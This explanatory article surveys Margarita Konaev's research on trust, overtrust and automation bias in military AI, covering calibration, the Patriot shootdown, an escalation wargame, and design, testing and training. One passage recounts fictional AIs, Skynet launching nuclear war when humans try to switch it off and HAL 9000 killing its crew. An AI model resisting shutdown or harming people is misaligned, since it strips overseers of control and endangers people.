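# Margarita Konaev on trust, overtrust and automation bias in military AI

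## Who is Margarita Konaev, and what does she mean by trust in military AI?

Margarita Konaev is a political scientist who studies military uses of artificial intelligence and Russian military innovation. In publications from 2020 and 2021, she and her co-authors argued that soldiers can trust AI too much or too little, that either error can do harm, and that armed forces know too little about what produces the right amount of trust.

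Konaev was deputy director of analysis at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. CSET's *Margarita Konaev* page now lists her among its alumni. She became an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, in April 2021 (CNAS, 2021). CNAS's *Margarita "Rita" Konaev* page still gives her that title, but its biography is out of date and places her at CSET.

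Konaev's work on trust starts from a US Department of Defense plan to pair people with intelligent machines. In a human-machine team, people and an automated or AI system work together on one task. Soldiers might drive the lead truck of a supply convoy while unmanned trucks follow, or a fighter pilot might fly alongside cheap autonomous drones. A commander might also use a decision support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions to the person who decides. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has described its aim as machines that work as "trusted partners to human operators". Konaev asks what it would take for a soldier to trust such a partner, and how much trust would be appropriate.

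Konaev developed her account of trust over about half a year. In October 2020 she published a two-part study with Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk, Tina Huang and Ilya Rahkovsky. The first part, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), examined the Pentagon's research budget, and the second covered the likely effects on military capabilities, deterrence and work with allies. That month Konaev also presented the finding on trust to defence readers in the Defense One article *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* Her fullest statement came in February 2021 with *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), which reviewed research on trust between people and machines. Konaev and Chahal then wrote a shorter article, "Building trust in human-machine teams", which is on CSET's website. Nearly all of this is joint work, and the claims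 are as much her co-authors' as hers.

### The definition

Konaev and her colleagues define trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its defined tasks. The definition covers both conclusions and tasks because the military wants very different machines. A robot acts in the physical world, so the soldier beside it cares whether it can do its task. An algorithm inside planning software only produces conclusions, and the user may hardly notice it. Konaev and her colleagues cite evidence that trust develops differently with each kind.

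A more common definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who reviewed research on trust in automation in 2004. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *Trusted Partners* quotes this definition in a note but defines trust differently.

Lee and See's definition of trust starts from the user's goal, while Konaev and her co-authors start from the system's defined tasks. These usually coincide, but not always. For example, route-planning software might always find the fastest road when a convoy commander wants the road least exposed to ambush. The commander could fully trust the software under Konaev's definition but would have little reason to trust it under Lee and See's. Lee and See also include risk in their definition. Konaev's leaves it out, although she cares about trust because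 military settings are hostile, uncertain and lethal. Her definition is narrower and probably easier for a weapons tester to use, since a defined task is much easier to check than an operator's goals.

Both definitions treat trust as something the user has. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which Konaev and her co-authors describe through a list of features: whether the system works reliably, holds up under new or hostile conditions, responds to its users, explains its reasoning, and leaves auditable records. A soldier can therefore trust a bad system or distrust an excellent one. Quoting a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, they write that trust "is not an innate trait of the system". It depends on how an operator experiences and perceives the system's behaviour.

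### Calibration

The aim is therefore calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do at that time and in that setting. For example, a hypothetical target classifier labels objects in a drone's video as enemy vehicles or as something else. It is right 95% of the time in open desert, but 70% of the time in a city, where walls hide half of each vehicle and civilian trucks fill the streets.

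An operator who learned the system in the desert correctly expects about 5 mistakes in every 100 labels there. In the city the system makes 30 mistakes per 100, and an operator who relies on it just as much will do no extra checking to catch them. The operator's trust has not changed, but in the city it is overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's abilities warrant.

Now suppose the operator has spent equal time in both places and concluded that the classifier is right about 82 or 83 times in 100. That average is accurate, but it is too low for the desert and too high for the city, so the operator has the wrong amount of trust in both places. A software update can also make last month's impression obsolete. Even calibrated trust doesn't settle whether anyone should use the classifier in the city. That depends on how well the operator does without it and how much harm a wrong label would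 do.

Konaev and colleagues call undertrust, which is less trust than a system's abilities warrant, a "trust gap", and associate it with disuse and lost time. They often call too much trust "automation bias". This is a little loose, because automation bias describes behaviour, the tendency to follow or rely on an automated system even when it is wrong or fails to report a problem. Overtrust is one likely cause, but an operator with too many tasks might do the same without trusting the system much.

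### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can't observe an attitude like trust directly, so they measure proxies for it. Some use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, to track changes in anxiety, excitability and vigilance. Others classify facial expressions to estimate a passenger's trust in an automated vehicle. Some studies observe behaviour, such as whether people take a system's advice or comply with its requests. Many use surveys in which people rate their own trust on a scale.

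The results are hard to compare because these methods measure different things. An operator may be vigilant because they distrust the machine or because they are under fire. A soldier may obey an alarm they doubt because ignoring a real alarm would be worse than obeying a false one. Konaev and colleagues note that people may treat a warning of danger differently from a less urgent message.

Survey results on trust are also hard to interpret. *Trusted Partners* cites a 2018 Ipsos survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. It also cites an earlier study of negative attitudes towards robots, in which the American participants had the most positive views. The two results need not conflict, since "AI" and "robots" may bring different things to mind. Even within the Ipsos survey, according to a note in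 the brief, one person may have been thinking of Siri and another of the Terminator. In a 2020 review of the experiments on human trust in AI, Ella Glikson and Anita Williams Woolley saw an "urgent need" to deal with the variance in measures.

Calibration makes the problem harder, because to show that trust is too high, a researcher needs comparable measures of trust and of the system's ability in the same setting. A survey score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a hit rate of 70 percent. So an experiment can show that trust went up without showing whether it reached the right level.

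### The budget count

All of these publications report that 18 of 789 components of US military research related to autonomy (2.3 percent) mentioned the word "trust", as did 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8 percent).

Konaev and colleagues took these numbers from the budget justification books for fiscal year 2020, in which the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA explain their planned research to Congress. They looked only at the science and technology program, which covers basic, applied and advanced research. The books divide spending into program elements, then into projects, and then into what the study calls components, 2,312 in all. The team searched the descriptions for keywords, classing a component as autonomy research if they found words such as "robot", "unmanned", "swarm" and "algorithm", and as AI research if they found terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" and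 "computer vision".

The two groups share 198 components, so the 18 and the 11 may include some of the same ones. Of the 878 distinct components across both groups, between 18 and 29 used the word, or roughly 2 to 3 percent.

It is unclear how much this proves, because budget descriptions are short, each service writes in its own style, and a team can study trust under another name. Konaev and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many descriptions contained related words, including "assurance", "reliability", "predictability" and "explainability", which they regard as elements of trust but "not synonymous" with it. They also allow that classified research may exist.

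The denominator is a bigger problem. A keyword like "algorithm" or "predictive" can include work that involves no operator and so would not be expected to mention trust. The more important figure is the share of human-machine teaming research that deals with trust. The budget study does not give it, because the researchers could find no set of keywords that would identify teaming research without missing many relevant efforts or including unrelated ones. Counting components also gives a small effort the same weight as a large one. One effort in the study, the Air Force's "Human Trust and Interaction", set out to "understand, quantify, and calibrate trust factors" in how airmen deal with autonomous systems, which is very close to what Konaev wants.

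Program descriptions that don't mention trust may not cover it under related terms either. Konaev and her colleagues read the descriptions by hand and judged that most did not mention robustness, reliability or explainability. They gave no count, since words like "robust" and "security" are everywhere in military prose, but they report that outside experts, including some in the Department of Defense, largely agreed with their assessment. The count for "trust" is decent evidence that trust was seldom an explicit theme in one year's unclassified research plans, but much weaker evidence that the Pentagon was neglecting the problem. By February 2021, Konaev and her colleagues were writing of an "apparent gap".

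### Why engineering is not enough

Konaev and her co-authors offer two explanations for the gap. Most research on trust had dealt with older automation that follows fixed rules, so researchers had less to build on when studying systems that learn. Trust is also hard to measure, so defence researchers preferred to work on properties they could engineer, an approach known as "build trust into the system".

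Konaev and colleagues accept the logic of that approach. A soldier in a partly unmanned convoy needs to know what the next truck will do when it meets an obstacle. Developers can require the truck to answer what-if questions in the operator's language, and then build that feature. They confirm that it works through testing and evaluation, which checks that a system meets its requirements and works in its intended setting. Konaev and colleagues find it hard to imagine winning operators' trust without this kind of engineering. But they call it "necessary, but not sufficient", because trust depends on the human, the machine and the interaction between them, and the engineer controls only part of that.

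People respond differently to the same machine depending on their age, personality, culture, past experience and level of stress. The Army Research Laboratory tested this in autonomous driving scenarios. Its researchers sorted participants into four groups by demographics, personality, responses to uncertainty and first impressions of automation, then analysed their facial expressions. The groups reacted to the automated driving in distinct ways, and the researchers concluded that a single measure of trust calibration, or a single change to the display, might not suit everyone. Organisations also matter, as Konaev and Chahal point out in the CSET article, because individual units have their own attitudes to technology, which training and exercises reinforce.

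Trust grows through repeated interaction, as each side becomes predictable to the other. A system that keeps learning after deployment can disrupt this process. Konaev and her co-authors take this point from Heather Roff and David Danks, who argued in 2018 that a weapon's ability to adapt could itself undermine its operators' trust, since its behaviour may change in ways they neither expect nor understand. Trust earned in a fixed, predictable environment may then not carry over to a new environment or a new crew.

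Part of this argument is true by definition. If trust is an attitude, no property of a machine can guarantee it, just as no property of a medicine can guarantee that patients will take it. The open question is how much the human side still matters when a system is reliable and its explanations are good. The evidence on this in 2021 was thin, as Konaev and her co-authors acknowledge. Much of it concerned older automation, and most of it came from laboratories. Their wording varies accordingly. They write that engineering "may not be sufficient" in the introduction to *Trusted Partners*, that it is "not sufficient" later on, and that it is "unlikely to be sufficient" in the CSET article. They want the Pentagon to use the study of people to refine its engineering, rather than choose between the two.

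## Why does she hold that too much trust and too little are both dangerous?

Konaev argues that the same ordinary influences can lead people to trust machines too much or too little, and that both are dangerous in war. Following earlier research on automation, Konaev and colleagues sort these influences into three sources of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the surroundings, the task and the person's state of mind. Learned trust comes from experience, including training.

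Any of these can make trust too high or too low. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, for example, younger adults trusted AI more than older ones did. If this difference is generational, armed forces will become more trusting as the young replace the old. If people instead trust AI less as they age, the gap will persist, and older commanders will tend to doubt systems that their soldiers accept. Stress usually increases trust. In emergencies, or when juggling tasks, people tend to follow a machine even when other signs suggest it is wrong. Experience doesn't reliably correct this. Skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who are used to very reliable automation are worse at spotting malfunctions when the automation is in control than when they work by hand.

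### From high expectations to disuse

Undertrust often starts with too much trust. People expect a lot from AI at first, particularly from virtual assistants and from software that works out of sight. When the system then makes a visible mistake, the contrast with their expectations leads them to overcorrect and rate it as less reliable than it is. Mistakes early in a mission seem to reduce trust the most. Once operators distrust the system, they stop following its recommendations, and the force loses the speed, coordination and precision that it bought the system for.

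Good systems make early mistakes too. Suppose a planning tool finds a sound route 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one bad route in the first five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the staff then go back to planning by hand and get it right 80 percent of the time, their errors double from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100. But this is undertrust only because the staff do worse than the tool, and a unit in the field will rarely know its own error rate.

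Konaev's military example is Squad X, a DARPA programme that pairs infantry squads with ground and air robots. In one experiment, squads moved through desert and mock city blocks while AI combined reports from soldiers and machines and sent the results to handheld devices. A squad that doubts the device will be slow to act on its information. Konaev and her co-authors cite no battle that an army lost because its soldiers distrusted such a device. Their evidence for undertrust comes from experiments, such as those in which people preferred human forecasts to better ones from an algorithm, or lost confidence in a robotic mule after it made errors. The harm in combat would be hard to see anyway, because ignoring good advice doesn't lead to an accident report.

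One of the causes Konaev and colleagues list fits less well. They cite research showing that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Someone could object to this even if they considered the machine perfectly reliable. Konaev defines trust in terms of confidence that a system can do its tasks. By that definition, this person doesn't undertrust the machine, and we shouldn't expect any demonstration of its reliability to change their mind.

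Undertrust could also weaken alliances. In their October 2020 study, Konaev and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 21 percent of respondents in Germany and Canada said they trusted AI, compared with 23 percent in Britain and France, 25 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Italy and 43 percent in Turkey. Commanders from the more reluctant countries might refuse to rely on systems that their partners use freely. That would make coordination harder, and the coalition might have to divide the battlefield according to what each member can do or will accept.

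The survey is weak support for this because it covers the general public rather than officers, and five of the seven countries are within four points of each other. Equal trust also isn't the same as calibrated trust, since two allies who overtrust the same targeting system would work together smoothly while making the same mistakes.

### Overtrust in the cockpit

Researchers divide the errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction that is wrong. Konaev and colleagues illustrate both with an experiment on 25 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation failures, which included wrongly loaded altitude clearances and frequency changes. When a false alert reported an engine fire, every pilot shut down the engine,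 although its other readings were normal.

An endnote in *Trusted Partners* cites a 1999 paper for these results, but that paper describes a different experiment, on 80 students. The study of pilots is in *Automation Bias*, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. They tried to improve the pilots' performance by making some of them more accountable for it, but this had no significant effect. Looking back through the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

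A note in *Trusted Partners* gives a good reason to doubt that the false fire alert is a clear case of overtrust. The simulator represented a Boeing 747, which can keep flying after losing an engine. If ignoring a real fire would be 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, shutting it down is the better choice whenever the probability of a fire is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. A pilot could therefore strongly doubt the alert and still be right to obey it. The note suggests that a single-engine jet would make a better test.

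The pilots' choice was an error even by their own standard. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded them before the flight that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" supporting cues that had never appeared, so some of them may not have known they had made an error.

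The 55 percent is harder to interpret, because the study had no comparison group flying without automation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe an earlier simulator study that did compare two groups. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75 percent complied. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

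In the study of 25 pilots, the more experienced ones were less likely to notice automation failures. But more experienced radiologists did better in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 27 participants rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, but only from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. One possible explanation is that knowing the task protects people, while long experience of a machine that rarely fails makes them careless, and experienced pilots have both.

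### The Patriot shootdown

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s had finished a mission over Baghdad and were approaching an area of central Iraq where the Army had placed Patriot batteries. Patriot, a highly automated system for shooting down missiles, misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile and raised an alert. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready". Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, it needed no separate order to fire. A few seconds after the launchers became ready, it shot down the aircraft and killed the pilot.

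Patriot had already shot down a British Tornado in the same war, and three aircrew died in the two incidents. Investigators put part of the blame on the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues, drawing on an assessment by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, use the F/A-18 case to show how the sources of trust can combine:

| Source | What pushed trust upwards |
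|---|---|
| Dispositional | Patriot operators were relatively young and junior in rank |
| Learned | Training gave them too little practice at telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles |
| Situational | They were defending advancing troops against missiles, under an explicit Iraqi threat of chemical attack |

All of this stemmed from an Army air defence culture that encouraged overtrust in technology, a habit that training and exercises reinforced. John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory concluded that the crews had acted as they were trained to, when inaccurate beliefs about the system's reliability were widespread.

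The explanation is plausible, though a single incident can't show how much each factor contributed. The effect of the operators' junior status is the least certain. Young operators may be more inclined to trust machines, but they may also have lacked the knowledge or standing to question an alert. Better calibrated trust in Patriot's classifications might have made the director doubt the alert, but the director might still not have understood the system well enough to know that, in automatic mode, readying the launchers amounted to firing them.

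### How misuse could escalate a crisis

Konaev also worries about mistakes with effects beyond one aircraft. In October 2020, she and her colleagues wrote that the short-term dangers of military AI came more from the technology falling short of its promises and inexperienced soldiers misusing it than from machines replacing people. An overeager military may field systems that can't interpret context and give them to people who don't know how those systems fail. In a tense standoff, that could start an escalation neither side wants.

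Their main example is a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The players representing the United States and Japan set their air defences to fully autonomous and linked them together to show China their resolve. Then North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan. The linked system engaged the missile, but it also launched counterbattery fire against North Korea, which escalated the crisis.

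Suppose that in the South China Sea, one side sends out an unmanned surface vessel as a decoy and the other mistakes it for a real target. A human operator who is fooled might still hold fire, perhaps to avoid revealing a position or because shooting would not serve the wider strategy. An autonomous system built to detect and engage that kind of target will attack. If both sides use such systems, the machines may also interact in ways nobody planned for.

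Some observers expect unmanned patrols to make crises "more likely but less dangerous", because a government is less likely to fight over a lost machine than over dead sailors. Konaev and colleagues report this view but treat the matter as unsettled. A government might easily forgive the loss of an unmanned vessel, but it would not easily forgive an automatic strike on a crewed ship. The wargame shows that such an escalation is possible, but one game can't show how likely it is.

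This overtrust also differs from the pilots' error. The players handed over the decision in advance rather than accepting a bad recommendation, partly because an automatic response can make a threat more credible and so deter an opponent. Someone who fully understands how a system can fail might still take that risk. Teaching operators about failure modes would therefore help with part of the problem, but commanders and political leaders decide whether to delegate.

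### Is automation bias the same as overtrust?

Konaev and her co-authors tend to equate automation bias with overtrust, but they also attribute it to people being "cognitive misers", who prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. These are separate explanations, since an operator might skip a check out of confidence in the machine or because checking is tedious.

Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives evidence that effort matters a great deal. In an experiment it describes, 80 students had to respond to 100 events on a simulated flight display, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, the students using it missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18.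 Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

Yet they underestimated the aid, which was right about 94 percent of the time, while their average estimate was 81 or 82 percent. By Konaev's definition they undertrusted it, but they still made errors by following it. Trust did make some difference. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44 in Skitka's table, although her text describes the relationship the other way round). Students with the aid also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84 for those without it. Taking the aid away would have prevented the errors it introduced but led to more of the errors that students made without it.

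Skitka then tested whether people notice contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. She gave 200 students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. When the students could see all the information, including how reliable each source was, they showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they fail to check for contrary evidence. The students did tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing, which may help explain the pilots' response to the fire alert. Reading a scenario is much easier than flying, so the study is only moderate evidence of how people behave in a busy cockpit.

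Jovchevski and colleagues think both explanations describe something real. They call it weak automation bias when a person follows the machine without looking at available evidence against it, and strong automation bias when the person knows of that evidence and defers to the machine anyway. They report that Patriot operators noticed that some of their displays were wrong and still acted on the system's classification, which looks like the strong form. Hawley's account suggests that training and obedience also played a part. If an operator has an unreasonable workload and no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the result automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later study that Konaev did not work on, defines automation bias as over-reliance, without specifying a cause.

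The cause matters because it changes the remedy. Accurate information about a system's failures should help an operator who trusts it too much. Putting the contrary evidence on the same screen as the recommendation may work better for one who is saving effort. An overloaded operator needs fewer tasks or more time, which a warning about the machine's limits won't provide. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people make more of these errors when they are busy, and ask for research on the effect of workload in military settings, but their use of the term makes it easy to miss the distinction between these causes.

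### Conflicting evidence, and the question of control

In October 2020, Konaev and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was "contradictory" on whether people trust machines too little or too much, especially in complex and dangerous situations. Studies may conflict partly because they differ in timing and task. The same person can overtrust a system before its first visible error and undertrust it afterwards. But a commander can't tell from this which problem a particular unit will have, and a campaign against overtrust could harm a unit that already ignores good advice.

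Machine learning makes prediction harder still. In *Trusted Partners*, published four months later, Konaev and colleagues wrote that more sophisticated machines could strengthen people's tendency to overtrust, or people might refuse to trust machines they can't understand. They left open which would happen, and looked to military organisations and their procedures to help operators avoid both errors.

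Konaev took up a different influence on trust in *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, a chapter on science fiction written after the US Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane with an AI co-pilot in December 2020. She argues that people in these stories trust intelligent machines only while humans remain in charge. The machine may be faster and cleverer, as long as humans set the goals. In the *Terminator* films, people trust the Skynet computer network with strategic defence until it becomes self-aware. They try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. For Konaev, trust ends when humans lose control, whether or not the machine is conscious. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* kills its crewmates without being conscious.

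Human teams seem to work the other way, since large inequalities of power tend to damage people's trust in each other. Konaev therefore doubts that lessons from good human teams will apply to teams that include machines. She sees a possible contradiction in the Pentagon's plans, because the independence that would make a machine a real teammate might also destroy the soldier's trust in it.

Films and novels are poor evidence of how soldiers will behave, and Konaev uses them mainly to raise the question. The chapter also stretches her usual idea of trust, which is confidence that a system can do its defined tasks. That idea assumes that someone other than the machine has defined the tasks, so it is of little help in understanding a machine that chooses its own goals. People can also be in charge of a system and still trust it too much, as the Patriot crews did.

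## What does she ask of system design, testing and operator training?

Konaev wants armed forces to build systems whose behavior soldiers can predict, to keep testing them after they enter service, and to teach units how the systems fail. The experiments she relies on support much of this, although they suggest that explanations help most when a machine is unreliable.

### From requirement to certification

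The US Army is interested in partly unmanned convoys because they put fewer people in danger. RAND researchers estimated that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. Konaev and colleagues use one small part of running such a convoy to show what "building trust into the system" involves.

Suppose a burnt-out car blocks the road, and a soldier asks whether the next truck will stop or drive round it. The answer must be plain, so designers need to build one feature that finds the relevant fact in the truck's planning software and another that puts it into words the soldier would use. Testers check that both work before certifying the truck.

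If a truck says it will stop for an obstacle, that answer is useful only if the truck then stops, so testers have to compare its answers with its behaviour, including at obstacles the developers hadn't anticipated. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking beside a bicycle. A truck with that weakness could give a clear answer about an obstacle it had misidentified.

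The answer also has to suit a busy person, because with fewer soldiers in the convoy, those who remain do more of the sensing and deciding. Konaev and colleagues warn that the most detailed displays aren't always the easiest to use, and that even a failure warning can endanger a soldier if it comes at the wrong moment. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, found no difference in workload between displays that gave people different information about a robot, but those people only had to monitor one simulated robot.

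### When explanations help

The Pentagon sponsored a series of simulations with a robotic mule, a small ground vehicle that accompanies an infantry squad. In one early study, the robot displayed its goal (such as returning to base), its priority (such as saving time) and how much extra fuel its plan would use. People understood the robot best when the display showed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome.

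The last study in the series added robot errors. Participants watched simulated soldiers and a robot cross a training course, where the robot sometimes misread events. It always gave reasons for its actions, and in some trials it also displayed the underlying logic. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who saw an error trusted the robot less, however much it explained. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low. Extra explanation raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

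Konaev and colleagues take this as a sign that reliability may matter more than explanation. The study is a limited test of that, because every robot explained itself to some extent and the participants only watched, so they couldn't use an explanation to prevent a mistake. People may also be right to lose some trust after an error.

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had 140 participants search buildings in a simulated town, following a robot scout that declared each one safe or dangerous. Participants decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence level, or with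 a list of what its sensors had detected.

| | Verdict only | With confidence level | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: trust (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Faulty robot: successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Reliable robot: trust (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Reliable robot: successful missions | 77% | 95% | 92% |

Konaev and colleagues cite only the finding that explanations had no significant effect on trust in the reliable robot. The results for the faulty robot matter more for Konaev's purposes, since machines in combat will make mistakes. Explanations raised the success rate of teams with the faulty robot from about 50 percent to well over 90 percent. With the reliable robot, the success rate was 14 to 17 percentage points higher with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only 21 to 30 people in each of these groups,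 the experiment could have been too small to detect a real effect.

When the faulty robot explained its verdicts, people trusted it almost as much as the perfect one. They also made the right decision about 90 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who heard only the faulty robot's verdict, so their high trust scores on the survey aren't enough to show overtrust. Wang and colleagues suggest that people rated the robot highly because its explanations made it more useful.

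Explanations seem to help most when a person can use them to catch an error before it does harm. Military Embedded Systems describes a similar result from another project under the same Pentagon initiative, in which people who had more information about a software agent were better at accepting its correct plans and rejecting its wrong ones. So a soldier in a convoy gains more from asking for an explanation before the truck moves than from getting one afterwards.

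### Showing uncertainty

The evidence is mixed on whether machines should display how uncertain they are. In the early study of the robotic mule, adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. In other studies, people found machines more trustworthy when they displayed their uncertainty, and teams sometimes performed better. Konaev and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the mission and the person, and call for research on which uncertainties operators most need to understand.

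It probably also depends on how accurate the estimate is. The faulty scout's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, so a low figure was a useful warning. But *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022) cites a report that a targeting system the US military tested in 2021 was right only about 25 percent of the time when it had to interpret data from different angles, while it estimated its own success rate at 90 percent.

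Such a display should make the operator trust the machine less when the machine is probably wrong, so higher trust is also the wrong test of whether the display is good.

### Why testing can't stop at delivery

The Pentagon designed its testing mainly for ships, aircraft and tanks. Testers follow a fixed sequence that ends when the equipment goes into production. Nurkin and Konaev argue that this approach doesn't work for AI, because its developers never really finish it. They want testing to continue through deployment, training and maintenance, with constant monitoring of how the system behaves in use. That would take more computing power, bandwidth and technical staff.

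A system that fails 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But that evidence applies only to the software version tested, in the conditions the testers chose. Testers may have to repeat the trials after a major update or a move from desert to city.

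Fighting also changes the conditions a system works in. In October 2020, Konaev and colleagues pointed out that buildings collapse, streets become impassable and civilians flee, so a system needs new data to stay accurate. Engineers should check each update, but that may be impossible in a war zone. A commander might have to choose between a tested model that is out of date and a current one that nobody has tested. Konaev and colleagues recommend focusing on traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data and design choices led to a system's behaviour. Traceability helps investigators after a failure but doesn't prevent the first failure.

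### A weapon that keeps learning

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) object to adapting weapons because adaptation makes them hard to trust. People can trust any tool they judge to be predictable and reliable, but adaptation undermines that judgement. They can still trust a comrade who adapts, because they have learned that person's values and preferences over many encounters. Roff and Danks think this kind of trust will be hard to build with a weapon, since "the battlespace is a dangerous place" to learn what an adapting machine prefers.

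*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguishes the ability to plan from the ability to learn. The distinction affects how widely the objection applies. A weapon could make complex plans with software that never changes, and testers could study that software for years. If the weapon also learns in the field, the test results gradually lose their value.

Konaev and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing to study how people come to trust such machines, both in laboratories and under operational conditions, alongside engineering work on systems that continue to learn. They don't try to refute the objection, and a proposal for research gives a commander little reason to trust an adapting weapon today. A force could instead freeze the software during missions and update it in between, but then it would again risk fighting with an outdated model.

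### Early trials with users

If combat is a bad place for soldiers to get to know a machine, they need to do so earlier. Konaev and colleagues favour trying some systems with users early in development, when feedback can still change the design. Mark Lewis, then a senior Pentagon research official, said the aim was to let troops experiment, find out what makes their jobs easier and discard the rest.

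DARPA did this with infantry squads in its Squad X trials and is doing it with pilots in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which makes their trust an explicit goal. The programme started with dogfighting (close combat between aircraft) because it involves many of the basic manoeuvres a pilot expects of a wingman. Instructor pilots monitor the AI as it trains. When they feel they can trust it in simple, predictable engagements, the scenarios become harder and more realistic, and eventually move from simulators to full-size aircraft. In August 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights, but for Nurkin and Konaev a key question was how to get pilots to trust the AI enough to use it.

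That question is only about undertrust. A programme that aimed at calibrated trust would also count it as a success if pilots learned to distrust the AI in situations it handled badly. Letting pilots' feelings decide when to move on is also risky, because a long run of easy successes can raise their trust even if they have learned little about how the AI handles harder fights.

### What training should teach

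Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that users who learn in training how reliable a system really is become less complacent and perform better. But training also makes users familiar with the system, which can dull their attention and lead them to rely on it too much.

Routine practice with a good system may hide its faults. If a tool fails once in 200 uses, a soldier who uses it 100 times in training has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing it fail (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Instructors therefore have to stage failures. In October 2020, Konaev and colleagues asked the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to work with the services and commanders to teach units how their systems might fail and what could happen as a result. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked practice with the kind of case their system got wrong.

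Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested a version of this idea. Thirty teams used a simulated drone to photograph targets. In each team, two participants worked with a pilot they thought was autonomous but who was really a researcher in another room. Some teams had a training mission that emphasised the pilot's shortcomings and encouraged them to keep working with it. Others trained with a pilot that shared and requested information early, and the rest had ordinary training. All teams then faced staged failures.

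The teams taught about the shortcomings reported steadier trust in the pilot over time, but performed no better than those with ordinary training. The teams that trained with the more communicative pilot took photographs faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. So knowing that a machine can fail may stop people overreacting when it does, but they also need to practise working around the failure. With only 30 teams, the study could have missed a modest benefit from teaching the shortcomings.

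### The link to AI safety

Teaching soldiers to rely on an unsafe AI system does harm, so Konaev's interest in trust leads her to the concerns of AI safety research, which tries to make systems reliable and keep their failures from causing serious harm. In October 2020 she and her colleagues asked the Pentagon to emphasise safety and security at every stage, from initial design to monitoring in use. They also wanted it to work with companies on subjects such as self-driving vehicles and to prioritise robustness problems that the private sector neglects.

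They also recommended common safety standards with allies. According to Nurkin and Konaev, there were still no shared technical standards for trustworthy AI by May 2022. Many companies had their own frameworks with different benchmarks, so one supplier's claim of trustworthiness might mean something different from another's.

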